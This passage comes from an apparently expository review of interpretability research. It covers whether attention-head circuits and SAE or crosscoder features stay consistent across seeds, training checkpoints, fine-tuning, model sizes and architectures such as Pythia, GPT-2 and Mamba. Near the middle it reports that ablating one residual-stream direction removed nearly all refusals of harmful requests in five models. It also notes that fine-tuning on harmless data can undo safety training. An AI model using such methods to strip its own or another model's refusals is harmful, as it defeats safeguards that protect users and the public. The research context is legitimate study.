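where A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that token i gives to the token before it and i runs from 2 to n. He then followed the highest-scoring head in each model through 16 checkpoints.

Attention heads that attend strongly to the previous token appeared around step 1,000 in every seed, after about 2 billion tokens of text. Training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. In larger models, these heads developed slightly earlier and faster, and the strongest ones gave the previous token a larger share of their attention.

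These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that start low and rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly. Pythia's early checkpoints also double in step number each time, and Trott's fitted curve puts the onset anywhere between 512 and 2,000 steps, so one seed could develop its heads in half as many steps as another without the difference being obvious. The gap between 0.99 and 0.95 is better evidence that seeds of one size resemble each other more than models of different sizes do.

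The heads' locations were less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, the strongest heads appeared in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. In larger models, the middle layers had somewhat higher scores, but agreement between sizes was low. How much the location varies also depends on how heads are scored. When Trott divided attention to the previous token by attention to the current one, the timing results stayed the same but the location results changed.

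Trott measured where heads attend, which doesn't establish what they do. A head could attend to the previous token and contribute nothing useful, or several heads could do the same job in one seed while a single head does it in another. He acknowledges this limitation and suggests testing the heads' role in predictions next. He also tracked only the highest-scoring head, so his results don't show how many such heads each seed has.

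Rivière and Trott (2025) report that heads that help distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word also shift between layers from seed to seed. Biderman and colleagues describe a related pattern in research on when models first acquire an ability. Near that point, runs can fall into clusters that generalise differently, each with its own internal mechanism. In such cases, an average over seeds would not describe any of the actual models.

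Van der Wal and colleagues, who trained the PolyPythias models, compared whole runs instead of particular heads. Across 50 runs (their 45 new ones and five that already existed), they found that task performance, representations of linguistic properties and the phases of training were generally consistent between seeds, although some runs were outliers. Models can be consistent in these ways and still use different components. A probe that reads a whole layer can detect the same grammatical property in two models even if none of their individual neurons or heads correspond. Because some runs were outliers, a study of only one seed could be based on an unusual run.

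### How few heads carry the answer

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, used an interchange intervention to test the causal roles of heads on IOI. Suppose the base prompt ends with John giving a drink, so the answer is "Mary". A donor prompt is identical except that Mary gives the drink, so its answer is "John". The researchers run the model on the base prompt, but at the last token they replace the outputs of a chosen set of heads with those heads' outputs on the donor prompt. The intervention succeeds if the model now favors "John".

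Let μ(S) be the share of prompt pairs on which swapping the set of heads S succeeds. The circuit size at threshold τ is the number of heads in the smallest set that succeeds more often than τ:

M(τ) = min{|S| : μ(S) > τ}.

This definition of a circuit is much narrower than the one Wang and colleagues used to find 26 heads. It excludes anything that happens at earlier tokens, such as detecting that "John" has appeared twice. It also counts only the smallest set of heads that can switch the answer, even if many others normally contribute.

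He and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's GPT-2 small and Stanford's five seeds of the same architecture. They tested every single head, all 10,296 pairs of heads, and all 16,384 subsets of the 14 heads with the largest individual effects, on 2,048 pairs of prompts. Because they ran each intervention instead of estimating its effect from gradients, the results have none of the approximation error of EAP-IG. The table gives the success rate of the best set of each size:

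| Model | Task accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Smallest set above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 0.072 | 0.466 | 0.905 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 8.4, 10.10 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 8.6, 10.0 |
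| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 8.7, 9.0 |

At a threshold of 0.9, OpenAI's model needs three heads and each of the five seeds needs two. In each seed, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of heads is enough.

The five pairs also share a layout, with one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. The head numbers within a layer differ, but those are arbitrary. In OpenAI's model, heads 8.6 and 8.10 are among the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, and the name movers are in layers 9 and 10. Each seed may therefore use one head of each kind, whereas three heads of the first kind are enough to switch the answer in OpenAI's model. Depth only hints at a head's role, so confirming this would require checking what the heads in each seed attend to and what they write.

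Stanford's models probably differ from OpenAI's more because of how they were trained than because of the seed. Stanford used different training text and its own training recipe, and its models also rescale the attention scores in each layer. If the seed alone could change the circuit this much, we would expect at least some of Stanford's five models to differ as much from one another, but they don't.

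### How much the threshold matters

At a stricter threshold of 0.95, the seeds no longer agree. Seeds 21, 81 and 777 still need two heads, but seeds 49 and 343 need three. He and colleagues use this to show that models that differ only in seed can have different circuits. The success rates in the table allow us to check how much of the difference comes from the choice of threshold:

| Threshold | OpenAI's GPT-2 small | Stanford's five seeds |
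|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 heads | 2 heads in all five |
| 0.9 | 3 heads | 2 heads in all five |
| 0.95 | 4 heads | 2 heads in three seeds, 3 in two |
| 0.98 | 4 heads | 3 heads in all five |

OpenAI's model needs more heads than any of the seeds at every threshold in this table. Its best pair succeeds on 46.6% of prompts, compared with at least 90.5% for the seeds, so the difference would appear at any reasonable threshold. The seeds' best pairs differ by at most seven percentage points, from 90.5% to 97.5%. Some seeds need two heads and others three only because the 95% threshold falls within that range.

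The agreement at 0.9 is fragile for the same reason. The best pairs of heads in seeds 49 and 343 exceed the threshold by less than one percentage point. The success rates are exact for the 2,048 prompt pairs that He and colleagues used, but on a new sample of that size they would have a standard error of about 0.65 points, so either seed could easily need three heads. The best three heads in OpenAI's model reach only 0.905, so it could need four.

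Training can move a model across a threshold too. He and colleagues followed seed 21 through its training and computed its circuit size at the 0.95 threshold:

| Training step | Success rate of the best pair | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.958 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 0.937 | 3 |
| 300,000 | 0.944 | 3 |
| 350,000 | 0.940 | 3 |
| 400,000 | 0.963 | 2 |

Task accuracy stayed between 98.5% and 99.2% throughout. The success rates suggest a small fluctuation, and at a threshold of 0.9 the circuit size would have been two at all five checkpoints. Reporting only the circuit size would make it look as if the model had added a head and later dropped it. The search covered only sets from the 14 most influential heads of the finished model, so it could have missed a better pair that was important only at an earlier checkpoint.

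This fluctuation of 2.6 percentage points within one run is more than a third of the spread among the five seeds. Some of the difference between seeds may therefore depend on when training stopped. Measuring how much would require repeating the analysis at several late checkpoints of every seed.

He and colleagues also calculated how much evidence a claim about circuit size requires. Suppose researchers want to show that some set succeeds more often than τ, with at most a 5% chance of asserting this when it is false. If the best set's true success rate is μ, any test that is sure to reach the right conclusion eventually needs, on average, at least

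ln(20) / kl(μ, τ)

interventions. The function kl measures how easily data can distinguish the two rates, and near the threshold it is roughly (μ − τ)² / (2τ(1 − τ)). Halving the gap between μ and τ therefore quadruples the cost. For the claim that two heads are enough at a threshold of 0.9, He and colleagues' own test needed a median of 391 interventions on seed 81, whose best pair is 7.5 points above the threshold. It needed 72,728 on seed 343, which is half a point above.

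Researchers usually just measure success rates on a fixed batch of prompts and compare the highest with the threshold. When He and colleagues did this with 100 prompts, they accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, they still accepted 16%. Picking the best of many candidate sets makes such errors more likely, because the highest score partly reflects luck on that batch.

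### Parity networks and larger models

With only five seeds to compare, He and colleagues also trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Each had six hidden units and learned to track whether the number of ones so far in a string of zeros and ones was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

He and colleagues exchanged hidden units in the same way as attention heads. A network read three digits, had the values of some hidden units replaced with those from a run on three other digits, and then read three more. The exchange succeeded if the network's final answer was the one required by the digits from the other run. Because the networks are small, the researchers could test all 64 sets of units on all 512 combinations of digits. At a threshold of 0.9, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

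These results don't rely on sampled prompts or on a search that could miss a smaller set, so they are the cleanest evidence here that equally accurate networks can spread a computation over different numbers of components. The measured circuit size still depends on the threshold, since two networks whose best pairs succeed 91% and 89% of the time would be assigned different sizes. In ten recurrent networks, the circuit size changed during training while accuracy stayed the same.

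He and colleagues then tested seven instruction-tuned models from three families (Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite 3.1), with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, questions about capital cities, and multiple-choice questions. Before each final test, they recorded the claim and the number of interventions they expected to need. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims that a certain number of heads was enough. The three failures all involved the smallest model at a threshold of 0.98, where the sets of heads with the most tests had success rates of about 98.0% to 98.1%.

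On capital cities, the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads at a threshold of 0.9, while the models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion needed three. The 1.5-billion model also needed one head fewer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.95, so the difference doesn't depend on choosing 0.9. But the three models differ in size as well as seed, and each size has only one training run, so researchers would have to train each size with several seeds to attribute the difference to size.

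The last test examined refusals of harmful requests, which earlier research had traced to a single direction in the residual stream. He and colleagues searched for such a direction separately in each of the five models that refused most harmful requests. Removing it lowered the refusal rate from 65–91% to at most 1.4%, and adding a direction found in the same way made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. The removed direction came from a layer between 13 and 19, depending on the model. Removing one direction was therefore enough to prevent nearly all refusals in each of the five models, but someone who wanted to intervene on a new model would still have to find its direction first.

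## Does a finding survive further training, fine-tuning and a change of model size?

Developers usually change a language model after pre-training, the first stage, in which it learns to predict general text. They train it on more text, fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples), or replace it with a larger model. If they keep training the same weights, each attention head keeps its position in the network, so researchers can compare old and new components without matching them first. A larger model has different layers and heads, so researchers have to work out which components correspond before comparing them.

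### Circuits through 300 billion tokens

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed four tasks through the whole of Pythia's pre-training:

| Task | Example prompt | Preferred answer | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary", not "John" | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he", not "she" | 70 |
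| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | A number above 32 | 200 |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are", not "is" | 200 |

Tigges et al. (2024) searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at all 154 checkpoints of each, and measured task performance in models with up to 12 billion parameters. Each search used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

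Every model except the smallest ended with about the same performance, and models of different sizes learned each task after similar amounts of text. The heads that support the tasks also appeared at similar times. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, while the models were learning IOI or just before. Successor heads, which make "12" more likely after "11", appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, as did induction heads in most models.

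The range of 2 to 8 billion tokens covers less than 3% of the training run, although the models that learned IOI differ more than seventeenfold in size. Still, one model could have needed four times as much text as another. The timing may be similar because every Pythia model trained on the same text, in which common patterns appeared equally often. It probably isn't the result of one lucky seed, because Trott found that previous-token heads also appeared at a consistent time across nine seeds.

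Larger models learned IOI faster only up to a certain size. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned it fastest, while those with 6.9 billion and 12 billion learned it about as slowly as the 160-million-parameter model. Tigges and colleagues left the two largest models out of the circuit searches to save computation, so it is unclear whether name movers also formed later in those models.

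### Heads that swap roles

The circuits kept changing after they had formed. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion, with 90% of training left. Head 5.9, the model's main successor head, lost that behaviour near the end of training, just as head 11.0 became better at it. Task performance barely changed, which Tigges and colleagues suggest may be partly due to self-repair, in which some components make up for the loss of others.

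To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, they first worked out how the fully trained Pythia-160M does IOI. It uses much the same three steps as GPT-2 small. Induction heads detect the repeated name (step 1), S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to it (step 2), and the name movers copy the other name (step 3). Copy suppression heads also help with step 3 by lowering the repeated name's score.

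They scored each step by dividing the effect of ablating the expected kinds of head by the effect of ablating every head that could influence that step. They relabelled the heads at each checkpoint, so the score measures how much of the effect comes from heads of the expected kinds, even if the individual heads change. In every model size from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the score for step 3 stayed above 70% from the time the circuit formed until the end of training, and the scores for the other steps were generally above 50%.

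This is good evidence that the general account of IOI stays accurate for longer than any list of specific heads. But the test would miss some changes in the algorithm. Its score for step 3 combines name movers and copy suppression heads, so a model that gradually switched from copying the right name to suppressing the wrong one could keep the same score. For step 1, the test counts heads with above-average scores for either induction or detecting duplicates. Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, whereas other sizes did.

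### Overlap and circuit size

Tigges and colleagues also calculated the Jaccard index between each circuit's components and those of earlier circuits, giving recent checkpoints more weight. Overlap was higher and steadier in larger models. Circuits became more like the final one as training continued, but the gendered-pronoun circuit changed significantly even late in training.

Some of this movement is probably noise. The searches used one small set of prompts per task, and Méloux and colleagues found that circuits vary with the prompts even when the model stays the same. A slight change in the weights can also move a borderline edge into or out of the circuit, as happened with heads in He and colleagues' checkpoints. When Tigges and colleagues weighted edges by importance, similarity to the final circuit rose more smoothly, as we would expect if much of the swapping involved minor components.

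Larger models generally had larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both IOI and subject–verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. Pythia has only six sizes in this range, and a correlation across six points must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so only the greater-than result is convincing by itself. Larger models also tend to have more heads (48 in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-2.8B). Tigges and colleagues think that larger models spread the same role over more heads instead of making each head more specialised.

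All of these results come from one model family, with one training run per size, so a difference between two sizes could be due to the random seed. The tasks were also easy enough for small models to do. Tigges and colleagues accept that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms, so models of different sizes might be less alike on them.

### Following features with a crosscoder

Features are harder to follow through training than heads. Researchers could train a separate SAE at each checkpoint, but they would then have to match latents across SAEs that may disagree anyway. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this by learning one dictionary for several models or checkpoints at once. For checkpoint c and token x, it computes

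f(x) = σ(Σ_c W_enc^c a^c(x) + b)

â^c(x) = W_dec^c f(x) + b^c.

Here a^c(x) is the model's activation at checkpoint c, and σ sets weak values to zero. Each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder, but all checkpoints share the latent activations f(x), so each latent has a separate decoder vector for every checkpoint.

The training penalty multiplies a latent's activation by the length of its decoder vector and adds the results over all checkpoints. This shrinks the vector at checkpoints where the latent doesn't help with reconstruction. If a latent's vectors have lengths of 0, 0, 0.8 and 1 at four successive checkpoints, the feature probably formed between the second and the third. The angle between the last two vectors measures how much its direction changed after that. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) applies the same idea to models trained on one task after another.

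In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints. To test whether decoder length indicates how developed a feature is, they trained probes to predict from each checkpoint's activations whether a latent was active. The probes made larger errors where the decoder vector was shorter, with an average correlation of −0.87.

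A crosscoder can still split one feature into an early latent and a late latent, which would wrongly suggest that one feature vanished and another appeared. Ge and colleagues did see splitting, but only in rare cases among very active features.

### When features appear and rotate

In both Pythia models, Ge and colleagues found some features that existed before any training. These weakened suddenly and recovered around step 128, then gradually faded. Most other features began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, when the attention heads that Tigges and colleagues studied also started to appear. The training loss had already fallen a lot by then, which Ge and colleagues attribute mainly to the models learning how often each token, and each pair of neighbouring tokens, occurs.

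Most features that formed during training lasted. Ge and colleagues counted a feature as present when its decoder vector was longer than 0.3, and most were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. A feature that forms at step 1,000 can be present at no more than 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%, so this is nearly the maximum. However, only 12 checkpoints cover the last 94% of training, so the crosscoder could have missed features that appeared and disappeared between checkpoints.

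The directions changed abruptly around step 1,000, so that a feature's vectors before and after were almost perpendicular. Part of this change may not be meaningful, since many of these features barely existed before then and their short vectors had no settled direction. Afterwards the vectors rotated slowly, and their final directions were still noticeably similar to their early ones. Ge and colleagues gave the decoders of all 32 checkpoints the same starting weights, which may have made the later directions look more alike but can't explain the sharp turn.

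Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, used a different method and also found that feature directions kept rotating. They trained an SAE on the first checkpoint, then started the SAE for each later checkpoint from the previous SAE's weights, so latent 12 in one SAE develops from latent 12 in the one before. In Pythia-410M, features for single tokens were usually present from the start, while features for broader concepts formed gradually. Many directions kept moving after the features' meanings had settled, and became stable only late in training.

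Xu and colleagues judged by hand when each latent's meaning had settled, based on the texts that activated it most. Some of the movement in the SAE's vectors could also come from the additional SAE training. A useful control is to keep training an SAE on one unchanged checkpoint and measure how far its vectors move.

The studies differ on how quickly features form. Xu and colleagues found that most form gradually. For each feature, they took the 25 tokens that most activate it in the finished model and measured how much more alike those tokens' activations were than those of random tokens. This difference rose smoothly over training. Ge and colleagues found both gradual and abrupt cases. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report clear thresholds in both training time and model size. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because any gradual increase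 will look like a threshold if researchers count a feature only once it passes a cut-off.

More complex features tend to form later, but the relationship is weak. Ge and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features. The ratings correlated at 0.31 with when the features peaked, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that respond to repeated sequences appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Step 10,000 is about 20 billion tokens into training, long after Tigges and colleagues saw induction heads form in smaller Pythia models. The date researchers assign to a mechanism therefore seems to depend on whether they look for a head's attention pattern or for a feature in one layer.

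### Changes that accuracy doesn't reveal

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, examined how features matter for subject–verb agreement in models with about a billion parameters from three families (Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM). They trained crosscoders on sets of two or three checkpoints, chosen where task accuracy or the activations changed sharply. They then estimated each feature's indirect effect, which is how much setting it to zero would change the model's preference for the correct verb. A feature's relative indirect effect at checkpoint c is

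|IE_c| / Σ_k |IE_k|,

where k runs through all the checkpoints in the crosscoder. A value of 1 means that the feature affects the task only at checkpoint c. These are four features from Pythia, with checkpoints labelled by the number of training tokens:

| What the feature detects | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "man", as a word or part of one | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
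| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Accuracy was above 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed about level. Many of the 100 most important features mattered at both 4 and 286 billion tokens, but others mattered almost only at one of the two. BLOOM, a multilingual model, also changed without becoming more accurate. Its most important features for different languages overlapped considerably more at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, especially among languages written in the Latin alphabet.

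The relative indirect effect doesn't distinguish features that help from features that hurt. A feature that improves agreement at 1 billion tokens and damages it at 286 billion would score about 0.5 at both, so the score would hide the change. Bayazit and colleagues also trained crosscoders with three seeds and used them to show that reconstruction was consistent. As with SAEs, consistent reconstruction doesn't mean that the features in the table would reappear in another run.

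Ge and colleagues found a turnover in Pythia-160M similar to the swapping of name movers, but at the level of features. On sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", three features connected with the phrase between noun and verb each contributed most to the right answer at different points in training.

### What fine-tuning changes

The clearest test of whether a circuit survives fine-tuning comes from Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They studied entity tracking, in which the model has to recall what is in one of seven boxes. In Llama-7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that locates the right object by its position in the text. They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model:

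| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model's accuracy | Accuracy of the 72 heads | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

LoRA adds small matrices to the model and trains those instead of all its weights. Random circuits of the same size had an accuracy of at most 0.01, so the old circuit still worked in all three versions.

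The original 72-head circuit explains only part of the improvement from fine-tuning. Arithmetic training raised Goat's accuracy by 16 percentage points, but the 72 heads alone reached only 7 points above the original model. When Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained nearly all of the original 72, so testing only the original circuit would have missed about a hundred heads.

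The figures also cover only the attention heads. Prakash and colleagues left every feedforward block active, so any changes fine-tuning made to those blocks could have improved the 72 heads' results.

They then copied activations from the circuit's heads in the tuned models into Llama-7B, which made Llama-7B better at the task. They traced the improvement mainly to better information about the position of the right object. Llama-7B could use the copied activations, which shows that the models still represented this information in compatible ways.

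*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compares circuits before and after fine-tuning and finds more reorganisation, with edges added and removed mainly in the middle layers and little change in the early layers. Both circuits consist of the top 5% of edges by score, so every edge that enters must displace another. An edge could therefore drop out because others became stronger, even if its own effect stayed the same.

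There is less evidence about SAEs, probes and steering directions (vectors that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour). In a 2024 study that Xu and colleagues cite, Kissane and colleagues concluded that SAEs "usually" transfer between base models and the chat models made from them. However, an SAE could reconstruct the other model's activations well even if a particular latent no longer had the same meaning or effect.

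The rotation that Xu and colleagues observed suggests how a steering direction might fail. If fine-tuning rotated a feature's direction to a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the old one, adding the old vector would push the model 90% as hard as intended along the new direction and 44% as hard in an unrelated direction, since √(1 − 0.9²) is about 0.44. At a cosine of 0.5, the unrelated push would be larger than the intended one. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, because a short fine-tuning run may rotate directions much less than pre-training did over billions of tokens.

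### Why researchers study the training process

Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers should treat a model as one snapshot of its training and ask why that training produced its behaviour. They want researchers to predict a model's properties before training ends, to step in when training goes wrong, and eventually to design training that produces chosen properties. A description of one finished model helps little with any of these aims.

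One of their examples shows that looking only at a finished model can mislead. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to a single class of object, so they seemed like a promising way to understand the network. In 2021, Leavitt and Morcos found that these neurons harmed performance. In 2023, Ranadive and colleagues traced them to an early stage of training and concluded that they were leftovers from it. This wasn't visible in the finished network, because the neurons were still active and easy to interpret.

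A series of checkpoints can also show whether a mechanism formed before the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If name movers had appeared long after the models learned IOI, they could not have been the original cause of the ability. They appeared at about the right time, but this is weaker evidence, because many other features and heads formed in the same few billion tokens. Researchers can get stronger evidence by changing the training. Biderman and colleagues describe how Chen and colleagues noticed that an internal representation of syntax formed suddenly, shortly before a language model's grammar improved. Chen and colleagues then changed when the representation formed and confirmed that it caused the improvement.

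The main objection is that developers have to deal with harmful behaviour in models they are about to release, and may not be able to wait for a theory of training. Biderman and colleagues accept that quick fixes are often necessary, but point out that fine-tuning on harmless data can undo safety training. Studying the finished model is also enough for someone who only wants to know what it does now.

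For many models, only the developers could carry out this kind of study. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3, for example, have no public intermediate checkpoints, according to Xu and colleagues.

### When to repeat an analysis

Attention heads and features can change while accuracy stays level, so stable accuracy is not a good reason to keep using an old analysis. A better first check is to run the old circuit on the updated model and compare its score with the range it gets on different sets of prompts. If the score falls outside that range, researchers should search for the circuit again.

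If the circuit passes, researchers who only want to know whether the old mechanism is still present can stop there. Those who want to disable the behaviour still need a new search, because fine-tuning may have added heads, as it did in Goat, and these could keep the behaviour going. Researchers who want to explain why the updated model is better at a task also need a new search.

Researchers need to retest a probe or steering direction on the updated model. They can refit the direction on its activations, measure the angle between the old and new directions, and check whether both have the same effect on the output.

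Claims that a model lacks some feature are the least safe to carry over to an updated version of the model. An SAE trained before the update has no latent dedicated to a feature that formed afterwards, even if it reconstructs the new activations well. To look for such a feature, researchers would have to train a new SAE, or train a crosscoder on the old and new models together.

A larger model needs a new circuit search because the old list of heads doesn't apply to it, but the earlier analysis can make the search easier. After studying Pythia-160M, researchers would know to look for name movers and S-inhibition heads in Pythia-2.8B, and they would have tests for recognising them.

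## Do findings carry over to other architectures and model families?

Model families differ in many ways at once, and a second family may lack the parts that a finding refers to. For example, a claim about attention heads can't be literally true of an architecture without attention.

### Induction heads

Induction heads continue repeated sequences using information from a previous-token head in an earlier layer. When "Harry Potter" appears in a text, the previous-token head records at "Potter" that the token before it was "Harry". When "Harry" appears again, the induction head uses that record to find "Potter" and raise its score as the next token. Because the record must come from an earlier layer, induction heads can form in two-layer transformers but not in one-layer ones.

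In the widest early test, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*). They defined induction heads by behaviour because the weights of large models are hard to interpret directly. When given a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence, and its output must raise that token's score. The tokens are random so that the head can't rely on pairs the model memorised in training.

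In models of every size with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, visible as a bump in the loss curve. The models also became much better at in-context learning during this period. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, which becomes more negative as a model makes better use of the preceding text. When they changed the architecture so that induction heads formed at a different point in training, in-context learning improved at that point instead. Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning.

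"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposes that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size, if the term includes heads that match similar tokens as well as identical ones. The paper rates its evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only medium and correlational for large models. Its 34 models therefore support the claim that induction heads are widespread better than the claim that large models depend on them. Other abilities may also develop during the bump in training loss when induction heads form, and a correlation can't separate their effects.

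### Two accounts of in-context learning

In-context learning can also mean picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, tall:", a model should continue with "short". *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified the attention heads with the largest causal effect on tasks like this in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI. These heads attended most strongly to the answers in the examples ("cold" and "small"), as an induction head might. But several of the heads didn't show the induction pattern when the model read repeated random tokens, so they aren't induction heads by the definition above.

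*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared the two kinds of head in models that include GPT-2 and seven sizes of Pythia, and concluded that they are distinct but correlated mechanisms. Other researchers had already found induction heads in both families, so the disagreement is about how much the heads contribute to in-context learning, not whether they exist.

The accounts disagree partly because they use "in-context learning" to mean different things. A head that copies names lowers the loss late in a long text but may do little to help a model complete a list of opposites, so each account could be right about its own measure. But Olsson and colleagues found induction heads that also seemed to complete more abstract patterns, so they would not fully accept this division.

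The correlation between the two kinds of head makes a causal test harder to interpret. If some heads do both jobs, ablating all the induction heads also damages the other mechanism, so accuracy on few-example tasks would fall even if induction contributed nothing to it. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to ablate only the heads that belong to one group.

### Indirect object identification outside GPT-2 small

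*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) repeated the IOI analysis on GPT-2 medium, because GPT-2 small was too poor at a second task in the study. All the components that Wang and colleagues had described in GPT-2 small were active in the larger model too. Together with the Pythia results from Tigges and colleagues, this shows which roles recur:

| Role | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | Pythia |
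|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the repeated name | Duplicate-token and induction heads | Same | Induction heads, with duplicate-token heads at some sizes but not at 160 million parameters |
| Steering attention away from it | S-inhibition heads | Same | Same |
| Copying the other name | Name movers | Same | Same |
| Lowering the score of a name | Negative name movers, which attend to all the names | One active head, which seems to lower only the repeated name | Copy suppression heads, which lower the repeated name |

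The last role changes most. Negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the score of whatever name they attend to, including the right one, which makes the model less confident in its answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that this limits the loss when the model is wrong. In GPT-2 medium, head 19.1 also lowers the score of the token it attends to, but it appears to attend selectively to the repeated name, so it seems to help with the task, as the copy suppression heads in Pythia do. Removing head 19.1 would therefore probably make the right answer less likely, the opposite of what a researcher might expect from the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

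GPT-2 small and medium share an architecture and a training recipe, so most of this table covers only two families. Seth and colleagues used EAP-IG to search for IOI circuits in six families (GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi). All six circuits preserved at least 91% of the behaviour when the other components received values from the corrupted prompt. When those components were set to zero instead, the figure ranged from 24% for Gemma-2-2B to 100% for Phi-2. These results show that the search runs on all six families, but they are weak evidence for a common mechanism because Seth and colleagues scored whole circuits and didn't identify what individual heads do in each model. A circuit can also include most of a model's components, as it does in Llama.

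Comparisons across families also need controls that comparisons across seeds don't. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) examines IOI, induction and factual recall in Pythia and Qwen2.5 at three sizes each. It keeps only IOI sentences in which both names are single tokens, because tokenizers divide names differently. It tests factual recall on facts that each model can recall, and again on facts that every model in its family can recall, so that differences in the difficulty of the facts aren't mistaken for differences between sizes. Attention heads also work differently in the two families. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, 14 heads share two sets of keys and values, so an intervention on one set of keys affects seven heads at once. In Pythia, each head has its own keys and values.

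### A transformer and a Mamba model

Mamba is a language model architecture without attention. Each layer keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far, called its state, and updates it at every token. A short convolution in each layer also blends the current token with the three before it.

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compares a 130-million-parameter Mamba with Pythia-160M. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the Pile, so they differ mainly in architecture. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents after each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24. They then ran both models on a million tokens and, for each Pythia latent, found the Mamba latent whose activity correlated with it most.

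They then made the same comparison with a Pythia model trained from another seed, and with a second set of SAEs on the original Pythia:

| SAEs compared with the original ones | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | Analysis seed | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a second Pythia model | Analysis seed and training seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | Analysis seed, training run and architecture | 0.74 |

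Mamba's correlation of 0.74 is 0.26 short of perfect, but the change of architecture accounts for only 0.02 of that gap. Two sets of SAEs on the same model already fall 0.19 short, and a new training seed adds 0.05. Without the first two rows, 0.74 would look like evidence of a substantial difference between transformers and Mamba. The 0.02 may be slightly too low, because Mamba has 24 layers in which to find the best match and Pythia has only 12.

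Researchers who correlated individual neurons in Pythia with hidden units in Mamba found almost no similarity. Gurnee and colleagues found that 1% to 5% of neurons had close counterparts in transformers trained from different seeds, so even that small overlap seems to depend on a shared architecture.

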